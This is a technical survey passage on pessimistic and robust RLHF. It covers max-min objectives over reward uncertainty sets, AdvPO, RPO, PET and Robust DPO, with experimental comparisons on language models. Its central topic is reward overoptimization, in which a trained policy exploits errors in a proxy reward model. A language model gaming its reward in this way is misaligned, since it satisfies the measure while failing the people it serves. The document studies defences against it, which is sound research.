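For an ensemble of reward models, Hahami and colleagues set the coefficient of the variance penalty to $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the policy's KL coefficient, so $\lambda$ needs no separate search. This rule doesn't require a gold model, but it does require an accurate estimate of the variance. If the estimated standard deviation is half the true one, the penalty is only a quarter of what it should be. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ freely in earlier work may have compensated for such errors, which is no longer possible when $\lambda$ is fixed.

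The rule also makes the penalty depend on $\beta$, which is unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. At a standard deviation of 0.3, lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 0.9 to 4.5 points. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further, which may justify more caution, but the derivation does not show that the penalty should increase in exactly this proportion.

### Checking whether the set contains the truth

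A designer can use new comparisons to partly test how often a 95% confidence set contains the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. In the earlier example, with 400 comparisons of A and B and four of C and B, the ellipse implies that A beats B 54% to 66% of the time and that C beats B 21% to 97% of the time. The designer could collect 50 new labels for each of many pairs and count how often the observed win rate falls within the predicted range. Each observed rate would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the designer would have to allow for that noise when interpreting the count.

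In a successful test, more than 95% of the true win rates should fall within their ranges, because the set has to cover all the reward differences at once. For example, the 95% ellipse for two parameters covers each difference about 98.6% of the time. The test pairs should also include responses from the trained policy, since a set can be well calibrated on familiar responses but much too narrow on those the policy now produces.

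Neither Hahami and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test. Hahami and colleagues' formula requires a calibrated reward model, but they don't check whether any model meets that condition. Wang and colleagues report that their three proxies agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs, which measures how often each proxy picks the better response but not whether its errors fit within the radius.

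Hahami and colleagues suggest improving calibration by training on graded preferences. Graded labels distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference, which standard labels record in the same way. They recommend the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded probability. The usual logarithmic loss can also use graded labels, so the labels may matter more than the score. Even perfectly calibrated preference probabilities wouldn't be enough to set a radius. A predicted win rate of 50% can mean that labellers compared two responses many times and found them equally good, or that the training data gave no information about either.

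### Counting the same error twice

Many methods combine a reward uncertainty set with the usual KL penalty. Since the KL penalty is itself a worst case over a set of errors, the combined objective guards against any sum of one error from the first set and one from the second. If both protect against the same mistakes, the policy is too cautious.

In the first example, where B's score of 0.8 could be wrong by at most 0.1, B is worth at least 0.7. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.2$, the KL penalty deducts a further 0.22 from a policy that always answers with B, which leaves 0.48, less than any plausible reward for B. If the designer believes that both sets contain the true reward, so does their intersection, and the worst case over the intersection is never lower than the worst case over either set alone. Adding the two penalties instead gives a value that is never higher than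 either worst case.

Xu, Kang and colleagues tested the combination on a summarization task. They used PPO to train policies on an ordinary reward model and on a pessimistic one, and a language model judged how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

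With neither the KL penalty nor the pessimistic reward, the policy failed badly. Each alone gave about the same win rate, and using both lowered it by 4 to 5 points. Double counting would produce this drop, but the paper gives no standard errors, and a smaller KL coefficient might have removed the difference. The unpenalized policy trained on the pessimistic reward had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 11.6 for the penalized one, so a policy that drifts far from the reference is not necessarily bad.

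Wang and colleagues also train without a KL penalty and use the divergence only to set the radius. If they added the penalty, the same divergence would both increase the radius and directly reduce the policy's objective.

A small KL penalty can still be useful because it limits the damage from errors outside the uncertainty set, such as those shared by all members of an ensemble, and helps keep the text fluent. But a coefficient tuned for an ordinary reward model already compensates for that model's errors, so the designer should retune it after adding the uncertainty set.

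## Training a language model on the max-min objective

The max-min objective contains one optimization inside another. For each policy, the adversary has to find the worst reward in the uncertainty set, and that reward can change whenever the policy does. The obvious method is to train two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the adversary's reward, updating both after every batch.

Gradient steps by the policy and the adversary can circle the solution without reaching it. Suppose there are two responses, A and B. The policy answers with A with probability $0.5 + p$, and the adversary sets A's reward to $0.5 + q/2$ and B's to $0.5 - q/2$, so the expected reward is $0.5 + pq$. The max-min solution is $p = q = 0$, but gradient steps don't lead there. The policy moves towards A while $q$ is positive, the adversary lowers $q$ because $p$ is positive, and the policy turns back towards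 B only after $q$ turns negative. If both take steps of size $s$ at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. At $s = 0.1$, the distance doubles every 139 rounds. If they take turns instead, the cycles don't grow, but they don't end either. A KL penalty towards the equal split damps the cycles. With $\beta = 0.05$ and simultaneous steps of size 0.1, they shrink by about 0.5% per round.

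Most practical methods avoid this chase by solving one side of the game exactly.

### When max and min can trade places

Solving the policy's side exactly requires changing the order of the game, so that the adversary commits to a reward first and the policy responds. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so the policy can only gain from this:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} f(\pi, r) \;\le\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \max_\pi f(\pi, r).$$

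The max-min and min-max values are equal if the reward set is convex, closed and bounded, the policy can randomize, and the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the reward. Expected reward is linear in both the policy and the reward, a KL penalty keeps the objective concave in the policy, and the reward model's training loss is convex in the scores.

If either convexity condition fails, the policy can score higher by moving second. Suppose the set contains only two rewards, one that gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, and one that does the reverse. A policy that moves first can guarantee only 0.5, by choosing each response half the time, while one that moves second can always earn 1. Adding all the weighted averages of the two rewards to the set removes this advantage, because the adversary can then give both responses a score of 0.5. But if the policy must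 give the same response every time, then even with these averages included it can guarantee only 0 when it moves first, compared with 0.5 when it moves second.

But equal values don't guarantee the right policy. When the adversary commits to 0.5 for both responses, every policy earns 0.5, including the one that always answers with A and has a worst-case value of 0. Adding a KL term makes the best response unique, and with a uniform reference policy, that response is the equal split. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that, with the KL term and a suitable class of rewards, the best policy under the adversary's committed reward also solves the original max-min problem.

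Neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. Usually no single reward model of the same size can compute the exact average of two others' scores, though a larger model could by running both. Likewise, a single policy network can usually only approximate a coin flip between two others. Training also finds good parameters rather than the best ones, so the existence of an exact solution doesn't mean that training will find it for either side of the game.

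Deployment can also undo the randomization. For the $L_2$ ball in the earlier example, the best policy mixed A and B. If an engineer configures the model to always output its most probable response, it answers only with A, and the worst case falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

### One penalty for the policy or one for each response

Another way to avoid solving the max-min game is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's score and then train as usual. This is exact when the uncertainty set is a box, where each response's reward varies independently, but it penalizes too much when the set couples the rewards of different responses.

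Take the ellipsoid for linear rewards, with radius $b$ and a matrix $M$ that summarizes the data. Let $g(x,y)$ be a response's features minus those of a reference response to the same prompt. As with shared and separate penalties across prompts, the exact deduction, on the left below, is at most the average of separate deductions, on the right:

$$b\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[g(x,y)]\big\|_{M^{-1}} \;\le\; b\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\|g(x,y)\|_{M^{-1}}\big].$$

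The inequality holds because errors can cancel in an average. Suppose two answers are both better organized than the reference answer, but one is more formal and the other more casual. Their features relative to the reference are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The fitted weight on organization is 0.6 and could be wrong by 0.1. The fitted weight on formality is 0 and could be wrong by 1.

| Policy | Estimated improvement | Deduction | Worst-case improvement |
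|---|---|---|---|
| Always formal | 0.6 | 1.005 | −0.40 |
| Always casual | 0.6 | 1.005 | −0.40 |
| Half formal, half casual | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

With separate deductions, both answers look worse than the reference, so the policy stays with it. The joint deduction is small for an equal mixture of the two answers because formality, whatever its value, changes their rewards by equal and opposite amounts. This guarantee covers only the average, so half the users may still get an answer 0.4 worse than the reference.

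*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* proves this inequality and concludes that its joint method, AdvPO, will find better policies than methods that penalize each sample. The proof shows only that the joint deduction is smaller at the same radius. An engineer can also shrink the separate penalties by tuning them, although no single multiplier would reproduce the table. The inequality also doesn't apply directly to the ensemble methods in the paper's comparison, because they subtract a variance rather than the width of a confidence set.

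Separate penalties have the practical advantage of keeping the penalized reward fixed throughout training. The joint penalty depends on the policy's average behavior, so the training algorithm has to keep recomputing it.

### AdvPO: an exact adversary on the last layer

AdvPO freezes the whole reward model except the weights $\phi$ of its last layer, which multiply the embedding $e(x,y)$ of the prompt and response. The adversary chooses these weights from an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat\phi$. The idea is that pretraining makes the embeddings generally useful, whereas the last layer's weights come from the preference data alone. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error term, which the method ignores.

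Let $g$ now stand for the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst weights are

$$\phi_{\text{worst}} = \hat\phi - \frac{b}{\|g\|_{M^{-1}}}\,M^{-1}g,$$

so the adversary needs no training of its own. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model computes an embedding for each answer and each reference response.
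2. The algorithm averages the embeddings to estimate $g$ and computes $\phi_{\text{worst}}$.
3. It scores every answer with $\phi_{\text{worst}}$ instead of $\hat\phi$.
4. PPO updates the policy with these scores.

Holding $\phi_{\text{worst}}$ fixed during the update still gives the correct gradient of the worst-case value, because a small change in the worst weights has no first-order effect at the minimum.

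In the example, if the policy always gives the formal answer, that answer's training reward is −0.40. The casual answer's reward rises from 0.6 to 1.59 because its error would offset the formal answer's. A penalty computed for each response separately could not produce this increase. The policy therefore moves towards the casual answer. When it gives each answer half the time, both get a reward of 0.50 and the policy stops moving.

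The reference responses are the baseline. The experiments use the preferred responses from the dataset, though the paper also allows responses from the initial model.

The extra computation is small. For a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, $M^{-1}$ has about 17 million entries and has to be computed only once. Each batch then needs one multiplication by this matrix and one dot product per response. The reward model also has to process the reference responses.

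The main practical difficulty is estimating $g$. Suppose the policy is already at the equal mixture, but a batch of 64 answers, the batch size in the experiments, contains 36 formal and 28 casual ones. An imbalance of this size is common. If the algorithm estimates $g$ from that batch alone, the formal answer's training reward is −0.24 and the casual one's is 1.32, although both should be 0.50. These errors tend to cancel over many batches, but they make individual updates noisy. Averaging over several batches would reduce the noise, but the estimate would lag behind the policy.

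The matrix $M$ can also make the set too narrow. AdvPO builds $M$ from the embeddings of all the recorded responses, whereas Zhu and colleagues used the differences between compared responses. If both answers in every recorded pair are polite, politeness counts as well tested under $M$, even though the comparisons contain no information about its value. The adversary can then hardly change the reward for being polite or rude.

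PPO implementations often divide rewards by their running standard deviation, but this deviation grew during training and gradually shrank the rewards, so AdvPO drops the step. The deduction also reduces the rewards, which acts like a lower learning rate, so AdvPO multiplies the reduced rewards by a running factor meant to restore their original scale. Any such factor also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The engineer still has to tune $b$, and the paper gives 1, 5, 10 and 15 as candidate values for $b^2$.

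### RPO: the game as a single loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues remove the adversary from training altogether. Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), starts from the penalized objective described earlier, in which $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average training loss of reward $r$ on the comparisons:

$$\max_\pi\min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

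Now exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the usual RLHF solution, $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z_r$, where $Z_r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its KL-penalized reward is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which leaves

$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

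Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. When this replaces $r$ in the square brackets, $\log Z_r$ cancels and only $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ remains. The part with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't depend on the reward, so it has no effect on the minimum. In $\mathcal{L}$, only reward differences matter, so $\log Z_r$ cancels there too and the training loss becomes the DPO loss. The reward now appears only through its policy, and we can minimize over the policy directly:

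$$\min_\pi \Big\{ -\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. The max-min objective produces this imitation term because the adversary minimizes the policy's reward relative to the baseline's. The adversary therefore assigns high rewards to the baseline's responses wherever that is consistent with the comparisons, and the best policy under such a reward gives those responses too.

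Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. DPO already computes their log-probabilities, so RPO takes no more computation than DPO. A different baseline, such as the initial model's own responses, would require generating and processing additional text.

The extra term addresses a known weakness of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose both start at a log-probability of −100, and training takes the preferred response to −120 and the rejected one to −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the preferred response has become about 500 million times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may not appear in the comparison data. Liu, Lu and colleagues treat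 a steady fall in the preferred response's log-probability as a sign of overoptimization, and the fall was smaller with RPO than with DPO.

At the weight they chose, $\eta = 0.005$, the imitation term is weak. In the example, the fall to −120 adds only 0.01 to the loss. At the start of training, the imitation term's gradient on a preferred response is a hundredth the size of the DPO term's. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin between the responses grows, and the two are equal only when the model's implied reward gives the preferred response a 99.5% chance of winning. So the imitation term mostly affects which policy is selected among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. Changing $\beta$ within DPO cannot have the same effect, because for a given margin it changes the size of each comparison's gradient but not its direction.

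A falling log-probability is sometimes acceptable, because a policy that finds better answers than those in the dataset must move probability away from the dataset's answers. With a very large $\eta$, RPO reduces to imitating the preferred responses, each of which may only be the better of two poor answers.

Language models do not meet the convexity condition behind the guarantee, and the practical loss omits the theory's requirement that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Without that requirement, a policy that could choose every probability freely would minimize the loss by giving only the preferred response to each recorded prompt. RPO avoids this in practice because a network with shared parameters generalizes from one prompt to another and because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. How pessimistic the trained model is therefore depends on the network and the training schedule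 as well as on $\eta$.

### PET: a pessimistic reward model before the policy

Xu, Kang and colleagues keep an explicit reward model and drop the KL term. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and replaces the policy in the game with best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no training and adapts immediately when the reward changes. Among policies that draw $n$ responses from a given base model and keep the one a reward model scores highest, the policy that selects with reward $r$ gets the highest reward under $r$. Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore solves the policy's side of the game exactly within that class.

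For each prompt in a batch, PET draws 64 responses from the initial model and finds the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to that of a reference response, while keeping the prediction loss on recorded comparisons low. After this fine-tuning, an engineer can optimize any policy on the resulting reward with PPO or best-of-$n$.

Ordinary reward training scores two responses per comparison, so generating and scoring 64 more adds considerable computation. Since the model that generates them never changes, an engineer could store the responses and only rescore them as the reward model changes. The later PPO stage takes the usual amount of computation per update.

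The game covers only responses that appear among 64 samples, and the guarantee covers best-of-$n$ policies, not PPO. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the model it samples from, far below the 114 that the unpenalized PPO policy reached in the summarization test reported earlier. A response that the initial model gives once in a million samples would appear for about one prompt in 16,000, so PET would rarely lower its score, but PPO could still find it.

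Dropping the KL term also brings back the problem of tied rewards. Suppose the reference response scores 0, the comparisons fix B's reward at 0.5, and A's true reward is −1. A appears in one of 100 comparisons, against the reference response, and wins by chance. PET weights the prediction loss by 10, so if that loss is an average over comparisons, this label has a weight of 0.1.

While A scores below B, best-of-64 almost always picks B, and only the misleading label moves A's score, slowly raising it. Once A passes B, best-of-64 picks A, and PET pushes A's score down about 25 times as hard as the label pushes it up. A's score therefore stays around 0.5 and is the higher of the two in about 4% of steps. The max-min policy would likewise answer with A about 4% of the time. But the final reward model only gives A and B nearly equal scores, and if fine-tuning stops while A is slightly ahead,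 a policy that maximizes the score always answers with A.

A KL term inside the game would prevent this. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, A's score would settle near 0.2, clearly below B's, and the policy would answer with A about 5% of the time. Without the term, an engineer should check whether policies trained on reward models from different steps agree.

### Robust DPO: reweighting a finished policy

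Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use a box instead of a coupled set. Each response's reward may differ from its estimate by at most $\kappa(x,y)$, so the adversary simply subtracts $\kappa$. Inserting this worst-case reward into the RLHF solution gives

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

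An engineer can therefore make a finished DPO model robust without retraining it.

The radii come from a graph in which the responses to one prompt are points and the number of comparisons between two responses is the strength of the link between them. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, the reward errors $v$ lie, with high probability, in an ellipsoid of the form

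$$\sum_{i<j} N_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2 \le \rho.$$

The method fixes the overall level of the rewards by making them sum to zero. It then sets $\kappa$ to the largest error that the ellipsoid allows for each response, which gives the smallest box containing the ellipsoid.

The earlier example, with 400 comparisons of A and B and four of C and B, shows that the box can be misleading. The table uses the 95% ellipse from that example, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.2$.

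| Response | Fitted reward minus B's | $\kappa$ | DPO probability | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.83 | 3% | 58% |
| B | 0 | 0.82 | 0.4% | 8% |
| C | 1.10 | 1.63 | 97% | 34% |

Reweighting moves most of the probability away from the rarely tested C. But A and B also get large radii, despite 400 comparisons, because the rewards must sum to zero, so an error in C's reward shifts theirs. The box allows an error of 1.65 in A's advantage over B, while the ellipse allows only about 0.25. C's deduction exceeds A's by 0.80, although the ellipse allows an error of about 2.5 in the difference between their rewards. The box therefore overstates the uncertainty about A and B and, in ranking the responses, understates the uncertainty about C.

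Reweighting reduces the compute needed for training but slows sampling. To sample from the new distribution, the engineer can draw responses from the DPO model and reject them more often when their radius is large. In this example, even the most efficient version of this method accepts only about one draw in 20.

Finding $\kappa$ is the larger difficulty for real text. The theorem requires comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt, but almost none of the responses a language model can write have been compared. In their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues replace $\kappa$ with an ambiguity score based on how strongly the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one. If that score is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and the policy does not change.

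### Playing the game while collecting comparisons

In theory, Jia's online method solves the max-min problem exactly after each new comparison. The practical version collects comparisons in batches and runs a set number of outer and inner training steps, so the engineer has to decide how many of each are enough.

Stopping the adversary's training too early causes a different error from stopping the policy's. Any reward in the set gives an upper bound on the policy's worst-case value, so an undertrained adversary makes the policy look safer than it is. When the adversary moves first and the policy responds, an undertrained policy fails to find the errors in the adversary's reward, which makes the reward look more pessimistic than it is. An engineer can check for the first error by freezing the final policy and training new adversaries against it from several starting points. If one of them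 finds a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a much lower value, the original adversary stopped too soon.

Jia also analyses an adversary that can set a separate reward for each token, with separate parameters at each position. The bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy then grows with the cube of the response length. For 100-token responses, it is a million times larger than when the reward model scores only the complete response.

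## Testing for reward overoptimization and for excessive caution

A max-min policy can fail by exploiting errors that its uncertainty set leaves out, or by giving up real improvements because the set is too large or has the wrong shape. A policy that never moves from its starting point would score perfectly on a test that measures only overoptimization, so a fair comparison has to measure both failures.

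### A test procedure

1. Divide the prompts into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing, and choose a judge that plays no part in training. The judge can be a gold reward model or a group of people.
2. Let every method try the same number of settings. For ordinary training, these should include several KL coefficients, and for a robust method, several radii. If a gold model helps to choose the settings, a different judge should produce the final results.
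3. Train each method from several random seeds. At regular intervals, record the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the initial policy on held-out prompts.
4. Plot both rewards against the KL divergence. Overoptimization appears as a falling gold reward while the proxy reward rises. Excessive caution appears as a gold peak below that of ordinary training.

Plotting results against KL divergence matters because methods move away from the initial policy at different speeds, and a slow method can look safe only because it has not moved far. KL is an imperfect measure of distance, though, because it adds up over tokens. A policy that writes 128 tokens has twice the KL of one that writes 64 with the same drift per token.

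Suppose a test produces the following results, with all rewards measured as gains over the initial policy.

| Policy | Gold at its peak | Gold at the end | Proxy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Robust, large radius | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Robust, moderate radius | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The ordinary policy overoptimizes and loses two thirds of its gain. The policy with the large radius never overoptimizes but is too cautious. The policy with the moderate radius is the best of the three, whether or not training can stop at the gold peak. Of the other two, the ordinary policy is better if training can stop there, and the cautious policy is better if training has to run to the end.

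A low gold peak can also have other causes. If the gold reward is still rising when training ends, the method may be slow, and a longer run would show whether it is. If the policy has drifted far and gained a lot of proxy reward, it is probably exploiting errors in the proxy rather than being too cautious. The proxy reward and the KL divergence at the gold peak help tell these cases apart.

A human comparison of two policies' responses needs enough comparisons to detect a realistic difference. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% requires about 200 comparisons without ties, and a win rate of 55% requires about 800. Unreliable judges increase these numbers. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and a system of AI annotators about 64%. If a judge picks the wrong response 30% of the time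 at random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,200 comparisons. Errors that consistently favor one style are worse, because more comparisons don't average them out.

### Nine methods on a half-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues compared worst-case regret, worst-case value and several other methods in the same training system. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's public dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the proxy reward model, they fine-tuned a 184-million-parameter model on 20,000 pairs of responses labelled by a larger gold model. They ran each method for 300 updates from each of five seeds, and measured the proxy and gold rewards on 512 held-out prompts every five updates.

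The table gives each method's best gold reward and the other measurements at the point where it reaches that reward. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the training data, and InfoRM uses a reward model with a compressed internal representation. Of the two versions of worst-case regret, the first spreads the bonus described earlier over the sampled responses and lets the radius grow with drift, while the second gives the whole bonus to a single response.

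| Method | Peak gold | Proxy at peak | Gold minus proxy | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | −1.10 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | −1.53 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | −1.15 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | −1.25 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | −1.67 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | −1.88 | 42.2 |
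| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | −1.61 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | −2.03 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | −1.76 | 33.3 |

The best version of the worst-case regret method gained 13% more gold reward than GRPO and 19% more than PPO. The single-bonus version, which follows the theory most directly, did slightly worse than both GRPO and PPO. The advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on the practical changes. In a separate comparison of four variants, spreading the bonus and letting the radius grow each helped.

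The table of peaks does not report variation between seeds, although the plotted curves show it. With five seeds per method, the 0.16 difference between the best regret method and GRPO exceeds two standard errors only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.13.

### What the gold-proxy gap measures

The fourth column is the gain in gold reward minus the gain in proxy reward, so a value of −1.10 means that the proxy reward rose by 1.10 points more than the gold reward. This gap may not measure how much the proxy overstates the policy's improvement, because the two reward models may use different units. Wang and colleagues set both scores to zero for the initial policy but did not put them on the same scale. Doubling all the proxy's scores would leave its ranking of responses unchanged, yet it would change the gap for the best regret policy from −1.10 to −3.63.

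The gap can still help compare methods that use the same proxy. It cannot detect excessive caution, because the initial policy has a gap of zero. It also depends on how far each policy has moved. PPO's gap is almost as small as that of the best regret policy, partly because PPO peaked earlier and had gained less proxy reward by then.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for worst-case value to excessive pessimism. Optimizing worst-case value reached a much lower peak gold reward than ordinary training, so it fails the test for excessive caution. But the resulting policy does not look overly cautious, because an overly cautious policy should have gained less proxy reward as well as less gold reward. This one drifted about as far as the best regret policy and gained slightly more proxy reward (2.55 against 2.53), while its gold reward was 0.64 lower.

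The shape of the set suggests another explanation. The $L_1$ penalty pushes the policy to spread its probability more evenly over all possible texts, which moves it towards unusual ones, where the proxy is least reliable. If this happened in the experiment, the method protected the policy against concentration but exposed it to other errors. Checking the responses would help decide between the two explanations.

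### How fair the comparison was

Wang and colleagues implemented the baselines themselves and report a search over settings only for worst-case regret. For the winning variant, they tried all 20 combinations of five rates of radius growth and four temperatures, and used the gold model to choose among them.

The comparison between value and regret is also not a direct test of the criterion. Both methods received the same information about the radius, but the same radius makes them cautious to different degrees, as the three-response example showed. The value method also used a fixed radius, while the best regret method used one that grew. A direct test would tune the radius separately for each method and use the same rule for changing it in both.

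All five of the other methods intended to reduce overoptimization finished below PPO and GRPO. This conflicts with earlier work, including the study by Coste and colleagues, which found that reward model ensembles help. The ensembles here used five small models built on different networks from the main proxy, so the result doesn't separate the effect of using an ensemble from that of using different reward models. Wang and colleagues also ran an ensemble that takes the minimum score for each response, the rule closest to the max-min objective, but left it out of the main comparison.

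They repeated the comparison with proxies of different quality. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, overoptimization was stronger and the methods differed more. At 95.2% agreement, the gold curves of PPO, GRPO, the ensembles, worst-case value and worst-case regret were close together. One would expect this if the methods differ mainly in how they handle proxy errors, and it suggests that a team with a very accurate reward model has little to gain from any of them.

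### AdvPO against PPO and uncertainty penalties

The language-model tests from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because they used models much weaker than current ones. The test of AdvPO is still useful because it compares several versions of pessimism.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* first reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, a proxy reward model of the same size and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold model labelled the training comparisons, and the researchers flipped the labels on 30% of them. They set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke severe overoptimization. On both the Anthropic dialogues and the TL;DR summarization data, PPO's gold reward eventually fell while its proxy reward rose. AdvPO, the paper's method, kept a high gold reward and stayed closer to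 the initial policy.

In this experiment, the researchers also tested whether the estimated uncertainty rises where the proxy is wrong. They scored the policy's responses every ten steps and compared the uncertainty with the difference between proxy and gold rewards. The last-layer estimate generally rose with that difference on both datasets. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily on TL;DR, and using five models did not fix this. This check is useful for any uncertainty set, because a set that stays narrow while the proxy's errors grow gives the adversary too little freedom.

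The second experiment used reward models trained on human preferences and kept a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses once in each order, because it often favored a response based on its position. If the two verdicts disagreed or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts.

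| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogues: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Separate penalty for each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three-model ensemble with a penalty | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
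| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but much of its advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Its margin over PPO falls from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also uses them. AdvPO without references loses to full AdvPO by 57 points, the same margin as plain PPO. The table doesn't directly compare PPO with AdvPO without references, but these results give little reason to think that pessimism alone improved the summaries.

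PPO improved with references even though subtracting a fixed reference score from the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The subtraction can make training more stable by removing differences between easy and hard prompts. In AdvPO, the references also change which reward the adversary chooses, as the theory of baselines predicts. When both methods use references, AdvPO's advantage over PPO could be due to chance on either dataset alone, but it is unlikely to be due to chance on both datasets together.

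The comparison between AdvPO and the method with separate penalties is evidence for a coupled uncertainty set. Both methods used the same last-layer uncertainty estimate, but AdvPO applied one penalty to the policy's average features. AdvPO won by 37 points on summaries and 11.5 on dialogues. However, AdvPO also had reference responses, and the AdvPO paper describes a search over AdvPO's radius but none over the weight of the separate penalties. The method with separate penalties still beat plain PPO, by 20 points on summaries and 6.5 on dialogues.

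The rules for choosing the final model may have favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. If PPO overoptimizes, that rule tends to select a checkpoint after the true reward has started to fall. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty had stopped rising. Applying AdvPO's rule to PPO would have shown how much of the difference came from better training rather than better checkpoint selection.

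### RPO, mixed reward objectives and Robust DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested RPO, which adds an imitation term to the DPO loss, on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models. They followed each model's published training recipe, one of which used the UltraFeedback preference dataset and the other a smaller mixture of preference data. They report that RPO did better than DPO on prompts like those in the training data, on MT-Bench, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares two systems' answers.

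These results support adding the imitation term, but they are weaker evidence about why it works. Liu, Lu and colleagues note that Pal et al. and Hong et al. had proposed similar combinations in 2024 without deriving them from a max-min objective. The term could help because it guards against bad rewards or because the responses it imitates are good. If the max-min theory is right, the benefit should depend on the choice of baseline and on how well the data cover it. Training with several baselines of similar quality but different coverage would test this.

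Yan and colleagues (2024) tested their mixture of nominal and worst-case rewards on a small artificial problem and on language models, including Llama 3 8B. The artificial problem had eight prompts, each with one correct response out of eight. For each prompt, an error-free annotator compared the correct response with two random others. The fitted reward model was still far from correct, and PPO learned a poor policy. When they added three reward models trained from other random seeds and gave the nominal reward a weight of 0.4, PPO found the best policy. Missing comparisons can therefore cause failure even without noisy labels. However, different seeds may produce more useful disagreement in such a small problem than they do in large language models.

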